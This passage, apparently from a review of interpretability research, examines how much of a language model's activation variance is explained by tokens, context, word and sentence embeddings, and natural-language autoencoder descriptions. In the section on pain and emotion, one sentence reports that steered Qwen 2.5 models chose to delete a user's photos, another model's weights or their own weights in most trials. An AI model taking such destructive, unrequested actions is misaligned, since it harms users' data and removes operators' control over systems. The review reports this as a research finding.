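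|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 32% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 22% |

The table helps less at deeper layers, as one would expect if the token's share falls. But there are only three layers, and Dooms and Wilhelm describe these autoencoders as undertrained.

Dooms and Wilhelm also compared the last activation of thousands of prompts with the activations of single tokens read without context. At every layer of every model tested, including Gemma 2B with its vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the nearest single-token activation belonged to the prompt's own last token, or a near-identical one, more than 20% of the time, compared with far below 1% by chance. So activations at every layer carry information about the current token, but an activation can be closest to the right token's and still be far from it. They don't report the R² of the table alone.

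Probing results are consistent with the current token explaining less of the variance in later layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that word identity is easy to decode from early layers and harder to decode from later ones, while grammatical inflection (such as tense or number) stays decodable throughout. Probe accuracy doesn't measure variance, though, so these results don't show how quickly the token's share falls.

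By the end of the network, the activation has to support a prediction of the next token, so it might be organised around that token instead of the current one. One layer before the end, Abrahao found that most of the variance was among activations with the same next token. The rest came from differences between next tokens. In every model except GPT-2 XL, differences between ten broad categories of next token accounted for about 4 to 12% of the total variance, and differences between tokens within a category accounted for another 4 to 13%. Including rare tokens, which raised the number of token types from about 500 to more than 24,000, barely changed these shares.

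Training changed the share of variance between categories much more. In the Pythia models, this share peaked at 15 to 21% within the first thousand training steps and fell to 5 to 7% by mid-training. It then rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes. The same texts can therefore give different variance shares at different points in a model's training.

### How much of an activation carries forward?

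Fitting a linear map from an early layer to a later one measures how much of the early activation carries over. In *Jump to Conclusions* (2023), Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues fitted a map for every pair of layers in a 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT. They ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through each model, took the activations at one random position per sentence, and found the matrix that best predicted the later layer from the earlier one. They tested each matrix on 3,000 other sentences and compared it with using a copy of the earlier activation as the prediction.

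The maps had a higher R² than copying throughout both models. In BERT, copying failed between most pairs of layers, so much of what BERT carries forward must change direction or scale between layers. Yom Din and colleagues show R² only as heat maps, but they give figures for GPT-2's predictions. When they mapped activations from early layers straight to the last layer, the top prediction matched the full model's 28 to 45% of the time and was among the full model's top ten 62 to 82% of the time.

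Their R² values probably understate how much carries forward in GPT-2. Its activations have 1,600 dimensions, so each regression estimated 1,600 coefficients per output from 9,000 examples. The overfitting formula in the previous section implies that this inflates the unexplained variance by about 22%, so a true R² of 0.70 would be measured as about 0.64.

These scores don't separate token from context, because the earlier activation already contains both. The exception is a map from layer 0, where the only inputs are the token and, in GPT-2, the position. Its R² is therefore a lower bound on how much of the later layer's variance token and position can explain. A full table could score higher because it can store a separate average activation for each token, while a linear map's predictions must be a linear function of the embedding.

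The BERT experiment is at the opposite extreme. Yom Din and colleagues replaced the word at the chosen position with BERT's mask token and read the activation there. Because the current token was always the same, a token table would explain none of the variance at any layer.

Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, fitted similar maps in Gemma 2 2B but scored them on individual features. They took directions from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder at the later layer and calculated R² for the activation's component along each one. For maps that ended at layer 10 and started one or four layers earlier, many features had an R² above 0.95. Fewer features did when the maps spanned more layers, or when they ended at layer 20, even if they started at a nearby layer. Szablewski and Masiak suggest that early layers have room to add new features, while later layers overwrite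 old ones.

They also estimated that, of 2,304 dimensions, the maps carry forward 2,198 across one layer, 1,453 across seven and 1,291 across ten. This estimate measures how evenly predictability is spread across directions, not how high it is. If the earlier layer explained 10% of the variance in every direction, the estimate would still be 2,304. The calculation also scales all directions to equal variance, so a direction with hardly any variance counts as much as the one with the most.

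A test on the model's output is easier to interpret. Szablewski and Masiak replaced the activations at 5 of 256 positions with predictions from ten layers earlier. This raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by only 7.1% as much as setting those activations to zero did.

*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) fits simple maps from activations at one layer to activations at the next, using one position at a time. Yoo fitted a separate map for each activation, based on its nearest neighbours' vectors at the two layers. In one comparison, the average error of linear maps was 41% of the activation's length, or about 17% of its squared length. Errors were often larger in middle layers, and in most of the models tested, larger errors went with larger changes in the output.

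A map applied to the activation at a single position still uses context, because that activation already contains information from other tokens. This may explain why, when Yom Din and colleagues replaced parts of the network with linear maps, replacing attention harmed the predictions least, even though attention is the only part that uses other positions.

### Splitting variance into task, token and their combination

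In natural text, it is hard to know which earlier information matters. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* avoids this problem by training small transformers on artificial sequences, each governed by a hidden task that the model has to infer. In the dice experiment, a task is a loaded six-sided die and the tokens are independent rolls. In the Markov experiment, a task is a set of probabilities for which of six symbols comes next, given the current symbol.

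The researchers used three tasks with 1,024 sequences each. They grouped the activations at the last position by task and current token, and calculated how much variance was left within the groups. They then split the explained variance into parts due to the task, the token, and the interaction between them.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice: unexplained | 1.2% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
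| Markov: unexplained | 3.7% | 7.1% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Dice: interaction, as a share of the explained part | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Markov: interaction, as a share of the explained part | <0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 42.0% | 51.2% |

Task and token together explain almost all of the activation variance in both experiments, and the share is highest in the last layer. In the Markov model, more than half of the explained variance in that layer comes from the interaction between task and token. This is probably because the probabilities of the next symbol in a Markov sequence depend on the combination of task and current symbol, while those of a die roll depend only on the task. A predictor that adds a token vector to a task vector would do well in the Markov model's early layers but miss more than half of the explained variance in its last layer.

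The near-complete result depends on the sequences having a short summary. In another experiment, the researchers scattered the characters of a balanced bracket string among random tokens. Grouping activations by the whole string and the last three bracket characters left nearly all the variance unexplained wherever the model had to match a distant bracket. Grouping by the number of open brackets left 58 to 84% unexplained. Only grouping by the full sequence of brackets so far reduced this to about 3%.

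The same researchers also tested a pretrained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with prompts that list statements by one of three personas and then end with the same cue. The last token is always the same, so any difference between its activations must come from context. They expressed each activation at layer 6 as a weighted mix of the three persona averages. As the number of statements rose from 0 to 128, the weight on the correct persona rose from one third to 0.95, and the plane containing the three averages came to account for about 85% of the variation. The prompts differed in little except the persona, so the 85% figure would be much lower for ordinary text.

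### Separating what a text says from its form

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, proposed a similar sum for models that write code. They write the model's state after reading a programming task as a shared part plus one contribution each for the function the program computes, the programming language, and the strategy (a loop or recursion):

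$$Z \approx Z_0 + Z_F + Z_L + Z_S$$

If the sum is right, switching from one function to another should change the state by the same vector in every programming language. To test this, Christensen and colleagues averaged the difference between two functions over prompts in other languages and added it to the stored attention data of a prompt in the language they had left out. They also stopped the model from attending to the task description, then ran six unit tests on the code it wrote.

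In the strongest coding models, these changes worked almost as well as ones calculated in the same language. Adding separate vectors for function and language also worked well, but adding all three at once was much harder. Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code, showed no such effect. These results are good evidence that the contributions are reusable, but they don't measure how much variance each one explains, because a vector can switch the program from one function to another while making up a small part of the state.

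Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, separated grammar from meaning in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. To isolate grammar, they averaged the activations of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "We can barely see the stars" and "You could neatly arrange the items". To isolate meaning, they averaged a sentence's translations into six languages. They then removed each average c from the original sentence's vector x:

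$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot c}{\lVert c \rVert^2}\, c$$

This leaves the part of x perpendicular to c. To see what this removed, they tested whether sentences with the same grammar, or paraphrases, still had similar neighbours.

Before anything was removed, sentences with matching grammar had a similarity above 0.7 at every layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Paraphrases had low similarity in early layers and high similarity through the middle of the network, with a clear drop only at the last layer. Removing the matching average reduced both similarities, usually by more than removing an unrelated sentence's average did. Removing the meaning average left grammatical similarity almost unchanged, while removing the grammar average had a larger effect on paraphrase similarity.

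This measure uses the rank order of distances between sentences, so we can't use it to calculate what percentage of the variance grammar or meaning explains. Removing a direction with little variance could still change that order if the remaining differences between sentences are small.

### Predicting an activation from earlier activations

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured the role of context without choosing a property such as task or grammar. They projected the activation at one position onto the space spanned by the earlier activations, which gives the linear combination of them closest to it. The explained share is the fraction of the activation's variance that lies in that space. With the previous 500 tokens as context, it was up to 80%.

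This figure comes from predicting activations from the model's own earlier activations. These come from the same weights and already contain the results of the model's processing, so the figure measures how much activations at different positions overlap. A representation built from the words of the text alone might predict far less.

The projection also fits its weights to the activation it explains, so it isn't a held-out prediction. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, even 500 random vectors would capture about 500/2,304, or 22%, of any activation. Lubana and colleagues compared their results with artificial signals whose statistics stay constant along the text, and found much more structure in the real activations. So the overlap is real, but 80% overestimates how well one could predict a new activation from its context.

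Cagnetta and Acevedo measured how this overlap changes with depth. They subtracted the mean from the activations, scaled them to unit variance, and averaged the dot products between activations a given number of tokens apart. In Gemma 2 9B, this correlation faded more slowly with distance in deeper layers. They attribute this to features such as topic, which stay the same over long stretches of text and become more prominent with depth. As evidence, they found that removing long-lasting features from the activations reduced the correlation, while removing short-lived ones did not.

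### How quickly does an early difference fade?

If deeper layers keep track of long-lasting features, an early instruction, such as a system prompt, might continue to explain a large share of the variance. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) tested how long a difference between two prompts continues to affect a model's activations. Xiang followed both prompts with the same human-written passage and compared the activations as the model read it, so that differences between the model's replies would not affect the comparison.

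The prompts differed by a single word, by paraphrase, by language, or completely. The main tests used 100 pairs of each type with eight passages per pair, and averaged the activations over windows of 16 tokens. The difference between the two runs shrank roughly as a power of the distance t from the end of the prompt:

$$\lVert h_t - h'_t \rVert \propto t^{-\alpha}$$

In trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. With α = 0.6, a difference is about 4 times smaller at ten times the distance, and its contribution to the variance is about 16 times smaller, because that contribution depends on the square of the difference. The variation between different passages stayed roughly constant in these models, so the prompt's share of the variance fell at about the same rate.

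Dilution explains part of this. If attention were spread evenly, a prompt of P tokens followed by t others would receive a P/(P + t) share of it, which eventually falls as 1/t. Later tokens that attend to the prompt can also pass its influence on, which slows the fading. Xiang found that training suppresses this relay. The prompt's influence faded more slowly in untrained models with the same design, with α between about 0.2 and 0.5. Xiang also proved that the difference must eventually fall almost as fast as 1/t if attention scores stay bounded, but the bound is too loose to constrain trained models at the lengths tested.

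This is compatible with the strong overlap that Lubana and colleagues found, because context as a whole can explain a lot even as any particular sentence in it explains less and less. Xiang chose the passages independently of the prompts, though, so retaining information from the prompts would have been of little use to the model. The influence of an instruction that stays relevant could fade more slowly. In ordinary use, a prompt also shapes the reply, whose text then contains some of the prompt's information.

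### Why these figures don't form one curve

The evidence on depth mostly points the same way. The current token dominates at first, its trace weakens without disappearing, and the contribution of context grows and becomes more long-range. By the last layers, part of the structure follows the prediction the model is about to make. But the percentages can't be plotted on one curve, because each study divides by a different total:

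| Study | Predictor | What counts as 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh | One direction per word | Variance among a single word's occurrences |
| Abrahao | Next token | All variance one layer before the end |
| Yom Din and colleagues | Activation at an earlier layer | Variance of each dimension, then a plain average |
| Szablewski and Masiak | Activation at an earlier layer | Variance along a single feature |
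| Yoo | Activation at the previous layer | Length of the activation, with no mean subtracted |
| Lubana and colleagues | Activations at earlier positions | Variance of the activation being projected |

Even a single study that uses one score throughout could give a misleading curve across layers, because the directions that dominate the pooled R² hold different shares of the variance at different layers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one principal component holds 93 to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 of Pythia-1.4B, but only 11% at the final layer. A predictor that captured only this component would score about 0.93 at layer 12 and 0.11 at the final layer, even though it did equally well on every direction at both layers.

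In the same paper, an autoencoder for the image model DINOv2 left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34.3% of the variance outside the largest component. A fair comparison of a token table across layers would therefore use the same texts at each layer and report R² both with and without the largest components.

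## How much do word and sentence embeddings explain?

Embeddings made outside the model give similar words or sentences similar vectors, so a regression can generalize from its training texts to texts with different words. A token table, by contrast, has no entry for a token that never appeared in its training texts, and it treats "Lyon" and "Marseille" as no more alike than "Lyon" and "although".

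The meaning of a high score depends on how the embedding was made. Static embeddings such as GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText record which words tend to appear near each other in a large body of text. Each word has a fixed vector, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit", and the average vector of a passage is the same in any word order. If these vectors predict part of an activation, the only computation on the passage that part requires is looking up words and averaging their vectors. That part still depends on knowledge from outside the passage. For example, the embedding learned from its corpus that Lyon is in France, much as the language model did.

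A sentence encoder is a neural network, usually a transformer, that converts a whole passage into one vector. It can use word order and context to distinguish between senses of a word like "sharp". If its vectors explain much of the activation variance, the reason could therefore be word associations, the encoder's processing of the passage, or both.

### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

The most detailed study of static embeddings and activations began as a response to a well-known probing result. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) asked whether language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or something closer to a model of the world. They gave Llama-2 models news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks, then used ridge regression to predict each item's coordinates or date from the activation at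 its last token.

The probes worked well on held-out names. For places around the world, R² was 0.88 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 in the 70-billion-parameter one. For the death years of historical figures, it was 0.79 and 0.84. The probes did much worse on places in New York City, most of them obscure, where R² was between 0.22 and 0.36. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark took the results as evidence that the models have the basic ingredients of a world model.

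They also raised an objection to their own result. A model might have a separate feature for each country and no map. A probe could then add up the country features, each multiplied by that country's latitude, and place every city at the centre of its country. The geography would come from the coordinates used to train the probe.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. For Llama-2-7B, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.17, where random guessing gives 0.5. The probes tended to put held-out countries in the right direction relative to other places but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a learned map, because features for groups larger or smaller than countries could produce the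 same pattern.

### The same probes on word vectors

Barenholtz repeated the analysis for places and historical figures, using static embeddings instead of activations. The table gives held-out R² for names that GloVe covers. Layer 0 is the embedding of the name's last token, and the later layer is the one that predicted best on validation data.

| Input to the probe | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
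|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 0 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia-2.8B, later layer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2-7B, later layer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

So word associations alone predict about half the variance in coordinates and death years. For example, places farther east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while places farther west are closer to the names of American universities such as "purdue" and "ucla". Barenholtz also removed the directions spanned by country names from the GloVe vectors. This lowered R² for latitude by 0.095, about three times as much as removing directions spanned by comparable random words, but most of the signal remained.

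The language models still have a clear advantage. Averaging Llama-2's input embeddings over the whole name gives only 0.53, 0.60 and 0.52, so most of the gain comes from processing in the layers above the embeddings, not simply from seeing every token of the name.

Barenholtz argues that this gain comes mostly from sorting items into the right country or century, which richer word associations could also do. Predicting each place's location as the average for places in its country gives an R² of about 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude is 0.35 for Llama-2, 0.20 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe.

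This argument is weaker than it looks, because differences between countries make up 96 to 97% of the variance in the coordinates. Nearly any improvement in R² must come from placing items nearer to the right country, whatever causes the improvement. A model with a real map that was accurate only to several hundred kilometres would also do well between countries and poorly within them. For death years, 99.6% of the variance lies between centuries, so the test is even less able to distinguish a timeline from a set of labels.

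### The share of activation variance

Barenholtz then ran the regression in the direction that matters here, from static embeddings to activations. The embeddings explained a third or less of the activation variance. This figure comes from the later layers in the table, so it doesn't measure how the share changes with depth.

Barenholtz fitted the regression on training names and applied it to all names, but doesn't state whether the variance share covers the training names, the held-out names or both. The difference should be small, because GloVe covers about 26,800 training places and the regression estimates only 300 coefficients for each dimension of the activation. By the overfitting formula given earlier, a true share of 33% would come out at about 34% on the training names and 32% on held-out ones. A held-out set from unfamiliar parts of the world might give a much lower figure.

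The activations come from names read in isolation, which limits how far the result applies. Averaged word vectors might do worse on ordinary text, which is longer and has context that can change what words mean. On the other hand, Barenholtz read the activation at the last token, and averaging obscures which token that was. A regression that also included the last token might explain more.

Although the predictable part is at most a third of the variance, it contains most of what the probes use. Subtracting it lowered R² as follows, with the range covering different static embeddings and, for places, both coordinates:

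| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, coordinates | 0.76 and 0.79 | 0.20 to 0.29 |
| Llama-2-7B, coordinates | 0.88 | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Pythia-2.8B, year of death | 0.70 | 0.21 to 0.25 |
| Llama-2-7B, year of death | 0.78 | 0.29 to 0.33 |

Much of this drop is a matter of arithmetic. The unexplained part of the activation is uncorrelated with the word vectors, so a linear probe trained on it can't recover anything that the word vectors predict. In ordinary least squares, its score on the training data is exactly

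$$R^2_{\text{unexplained part}} = R^2_{\text{activations and word vectors}} - R^2_{\text{word vectors}}$$

Adding GloVe vectors to the activations raised R² by at most 0.01, so the first term on the right of the formula is about 0.88 for Llama-2. Subtracting GloVe's own scores, 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, gives 0.41 and 0.35. Static embeddings that predict coordinates better than GloVe give lower values. The formula is approximate because of ridge penalties and held-out scoring, but the results are close to Barenholtz's 0.27 to 0.39.

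The drop therefore largely reflects two simpler facts, that word vectors predict about half the variance in coordinates and that the activations already contain the information the word vectors use. The useful addition is that removing a third or less of the activation variance was enough to remove all of that information. The drop doesn't show that Llama-2 locates places by word association.

Neither of the null tests described earlier produced a similar drop, but the random-direction test is fairly easy to pass. Each random direction holds an average share of the variance, so removing a third of the variance means removing about a third of all dimensions, and a new probe can usually find the same information in the rest. The test that assigned word vectors to the wrong names is a better check because it uses the same regression.

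### Removing country and century

Barenholtz also predicted the activations from a much simpler description, a label for each place's country or each historical figure's century of death. The country labels accounted for a fifth to a quarter of the activation variance for places, and the century labels accounted for less than 4% for historical figures.

Subtracting the predictable part reduced R² to 0.01 or less in both models, for both coordinates and death years. The same arithmetic explains this, because only 3 to 4% of the variance in coordinates and 0.4% of the variance in death years is left for a new probe to predict. Less than 4% of the activation variance can carry almost all the information a probe uses to predict when a person died.

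The activations do contain some geographic information finer than country. With country removed, a new probe ordered places within countries better than the original had. For Llama-2, the correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. The original probe did worse because it had to fit the large differences between countries, which left little weight for the small differences within them.

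When Barenholtz also removed what static word embeddings predicted beyond the country labels, the two correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 after removing random directions with the same variance. The embeddings therefore share part of the information behind the correlations. Barenholtz doesn't report how much extra activation variance the embeddings explained at this step, so we can't tell how much of the original third of the variance reflected only country membership.

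### When the embedding knows which Paris is meant

Averaged word vectors are identical for two places with the same name, and they don't encode that several words together name a particular person. Some of the language models' advantage might therefore come from identifying what a name refers to rather than from containing more information about places. To test this, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which has one static vector for each Wikipedia article. Each vector is trained to predict the words around links to its article and the other articles linked with it.

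These vectors closed most of the gap. The scores below cover only the 89% of places and 63% of figures that have an article vector.

| Input to the probe | Latitude | Longitude | Median error, places | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
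| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Article vectors have about the same R² as Pythia on coordinates and come very close to Llama-2's R² on death years. But Pythia's median error on coordinates is half that of the article vectors. R² squares the errors, so a few places that Pythia puts on the wrong side of the world can offset its greater accuracy elsewhere.

The comparison also favours the article vectors. Barenholtz specifies which entity each name refers to, while a language model has to infer it, and the vectors come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the datasets. Barenholtz presents the result as proof that fixed associations can support this accuracy once someone has identified the entity, not as a fair comparison with the models. The result also compares probes, so it doesn't measure how much activation variance article vectors would predict. They might well predict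 more than averaged word vectors, since a language model's later layers usually have to represent the entity rather than the words of its name.

None of these representations did well when Barenholtz held out whole continents. Word vectors and language models had the negative scores reported earlier, and article vectors had an R² of −0.03 for latitude and −0.68 for longitude. These results are partly due to the test being unfair to a linear probe. The Americas lie west of nearly everything else in the data, so a probe trained on the other continents has to predict longitudes outside its training range. Llama-2's median longitude error for the Americas was 152 degrees.

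Europe is a better test because the other continents cover its range of latitudes and longitudes. The Llama-2 probe still missed latitude by a median of 34 degrees there, compared with 3 degrees on a random split. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes had done better on held-out countries, but those countries usually have neighbours in the training data with similar languages, institutions and climates. Together, the two tests suggest the probes depend heavily on regional associations. They don't rule out a map whose relation to latitude and longitude is nonlinear or differs between regions.

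The language models had a small advantage over the static vectors in predicting death years. When Barenholtz held out one block of years at a time, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but between −0.11 and −0.27 for the static vectors.

### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz applied the same check to claims about internal states. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a representation of pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 200 sentences, some about pain and others, as controls, about related states such as fear, anger or a harmless bodily sensation. They then subtracted the average activation for the controls from the average for the pain sentences. The resulting direction separated new pain sentences from controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence scores higher than a randomly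 chosen control, so 0.5 is chance.

Static word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88 on the same sentences. The overlap between pain and fear is small or large depending on which sentences the pain direction is measured against, and the word vectors reproduced this pattern too. But they were much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71, which the language models did in every case. So word associations explain much of the separation, but not all of it.

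Anthropic researchers led by Nicholas Sofroniew claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has representations of broad emotion concepts that work across many contexts and influence what the model does, as summarised in *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026). The researchers call these functional emotions, and *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critical assessment, notes that they don't claim Claude feels anything. To separate the concepts from the words, the researchers used stories that never name the emotion or use a direct synonym.

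The original stories aren't public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another researcher had generated with the same instructions, covering 12 emotions. Averaged word vectors assigned stories on new topics to the right emotion 41 to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. Directions built only from the vectors of words such as "sad" reached 28 to 33%. So the stories still contain vocabulary associated with each emotion, even though they leave out its name.

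Word vectors can't explain the results of experiments that change a model's behaviour. Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction to the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 models and let them choose between two buttons. The models chose to delete the user's photos, another model's weights or their own in 51 to 94% of trials, compared with 0 to 5% without the change. A random direction of the same length had far less effect. Averaged word vectors also can't be used to test cases where a single quantity, such as the size of a dose, changes while the wording stays nearly constant. Both kinds of experiment are better evidence about the model than decoding is, though neither measures what share of the activation variance a concept explains.

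### Word vectors in ordinary sentences

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) predicted the activations of BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, from 100-dimensional fastText word vectors and a set of grammatical features, such as a word's part of speech and its depth in the sentence's syntax tree. They used running text from audiobook transcripts, about 180,000 tokens in all. They fitted ridge regressions on 80% of the data and reported scores on the rest for every layer.

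Shen and colleagues compared the two sets of features by removing each in turn and measuring how much the unexplained variance rose. At every layer of BERT, it rose more when they removed the word vectors than when they removed grammar, but it rose in both cases, so grammar explains some variance that the word vectors don't. Results were similar in the other two text models.

They report the unexplained variance only as curves, and they warn against reading much into its absolute level or into comparisons between feature sets of different sizes. In a speech model, they found that the fastText vectors kept only 57% of their contribution when compressed to 25 principal components, and 29% when compressed to 10. Embedding size can therefore matter a great deal, and Barenholtz's figure of a third might be higher with longer vectors.

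Their speech experiments also show that a feature can be decoded from activations even when it explains little of their variance. In a model trained to identify speakers, probes could read speech sounds from the top layers fairly well, but those sounds helped predict almost none of the activations' variance, and the speaker's identity explained nearly all of it.

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, asked eight larger language models which of 5,000 nouns go together, and used the answers to predict how similar the models' activations were for pairs of nouns. The answers improved predictions for held-out words even after accounting for similarities from fastText, BERT and the other language models. The similarity measure records only the angles between activation vectors, so these results don't show how much activation variance is explained. But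 they suggest that word vectors and a simple encoder miss some of each model's semantic structure.

### Few results exist for sentence encoders

Few researchers, if any, have repeated these regressions with a modern sentence encoder and published held-out R² at every layer of a large language model. Researchers more often do the reverse and predict embeddings from activations. *ParaScopes* (2025) uses the activations of Llama 3.2 3B to predict the paragraph embeddings that an encoder called SONAR produces. *One Model Is Enough* (2026) predicts the vector that an embedding model would give a search query, so that an AI agent can search documents without running the embedding model.

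As with any probe, predicting a sentence embedding accurately from an activation doesn't show how much of the activation's variance the embedding explains. Suppose an activation has two independent dimensions. One is a copy of a one-number sentence embedding and has a variance of 1, while the other is unrelated to the embedding and has a variance of 9. The activation predicts the embedding perfectly, with an R² of 1, but the embedding explains only 1 of the activation's 10 units of variance, for an R² of 0.1.

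Even a high score in the right direction would be hard to interpret, because many of the best encoders are language models themselves. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes how developers turn them into encoders. E5-Mistral and LLM2Vec take a model trained to predict the next token and train it further to produce embeddings. PromptEOL needs no further training. It prompts an ordinary language model to express a sentence in one word and uses the model's activation at the end of the prompt. Qwen3 Embedding is built on Qwen3 language models, as *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) notes.

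If we predicted Qwen3's activations from Qwen3 Embedding, the score would partly measure how much the encoder still resembles the model it came from. If we used PromptEOL with the same model on both sides, the regression would predict some of that model's activations from others. An encoder from another family avoids the shared origin, but two networks trained on similar text may still process a sentence in similar ways. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) found that Qwen2.5's activations on a prompt predict Gemma 4's average activation over its answer almost as well as Gemma 4's own activations on the prompt do.

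The ceiling formula doesn't help either, because the ceiling is 100% for any encoder that gives every text its own vector. The score of a linear regression depends on whether the encoder already represents the information in a form that maps linearly onto the model's activations. Unlike a static embedding, an encoder processes the passage to produce that form, so the same R² could mean either that the activation reflects something simple in the text or that both networks carried out the same complicated analysis.

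A series of regressions with increasingly capable text representations would narrow this down. It could start with static vectors, then add an encoder with random weights, one trained separately from the target model, and one from the target's own family. The gain in explained variance at each step would show how much more processing helps, provided the comparison controls for the number of features. Each encoder should read only the prefix, because an embedding of the full sentence includes words that the language model hasn't reached yet.

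Developers train sentence encoders to give paraphrases similar vectors, so an encoder may discard the exact wording and the last token's identity. Both can strongly affect an activation, so losing them could also explain a low score. A regression that combines the encoder with a token table would test this explanation.

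## How much can be rebuilt from a written description?

A written description can record things that averaged word vectors lose, such as who did what to whom. Using one in a regression requires a predictor that reads English and outputs an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic trained such a predictor as one half of a natural language autoencoder, a method they published in May 2026. They wanted readable descriptions of what a model's activations contain, and they tracked training by FVE, the pooled share of variance explained.

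### From activation to paragraph and back

The autoencoder has two parts that both start as copies of the target model, whose activations the researchers want to describe. The first part, the activation verbalizer, gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The rescaled activation replaces the embedding of one token in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, up to about 500 tokens in total.

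The second part, the activation reconstructor, keeps only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt. A learned linear map with an offset then turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into a prediction of the original activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start, because a verbalizer that is just a copy of the target model has no training in reading activations and writes nonsense. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5, which sees only the text, to list the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They then train the verbalizer to write Claude's list from the activation, and the reconstructor to predict the activation from the list.

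The two parts then train together without Claude. The verbalizer writes descriptions, the reconstructor turns each one into a vector, and reinforcement learning makes the descriptions that led to small reconstruction errors more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor takes an ordinary regression step on the same descriptions. Low reconstruction error doesn't require readable text, so a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start.

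The reconstructor is a nonlinear regression from text to activations. It is far more flexible than ridge regression and starts with the target model's own weights. Given the original text instead of a description, it would mostly have to repeat a calculation those weights already perform, so much of its error probably comes from what the description leaves out or gets wrong.

### The FVE figures and their scale

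The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. These figures come from autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each trained at one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

Open models give similar results. The model card for Anthropic's Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder, *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, lists an FVE of 0.752 at layer 20. That figure comes from the training set, so it isn't strictly a held-out R². ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reports that FVE at layer 42 rose from 53% to about 78% over 800 steps of reinforcement learning.

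With activations and predictions rescaled to length 1, the error depends only on the angle between them, as *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes:

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 = 2(1 - \cos(h, \hat h))$$

If the mean of the activations has length m, their total variance is 1 − m². When m is 0.7, the variance is 0.51, so an FVE of 0.75 means an average cosine similarity of about 0.94, and an FVE of 0 means about 0.75. A high cosine similarity can therefore accompany a poor reconstruction when activations share a large common component.

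### What the warm-start figure measures

The figure of 0.3 to 0.4 could be the reconstructor's score on Claude's descriptions, in which case it measures how much a text-only description explains. It could also be the score for the full round trip, in which the verbalizer first writes its own description from the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on Gemma-3-27B raised the fraction of variance explained (FVE) from 0.38 to 0.71, in a stage that begins with the verbalizer's own descriptions. They don't explicitly state what this FVE measures, but their appendix and training figures suggest that it measures the round trip from activation to written description and back.

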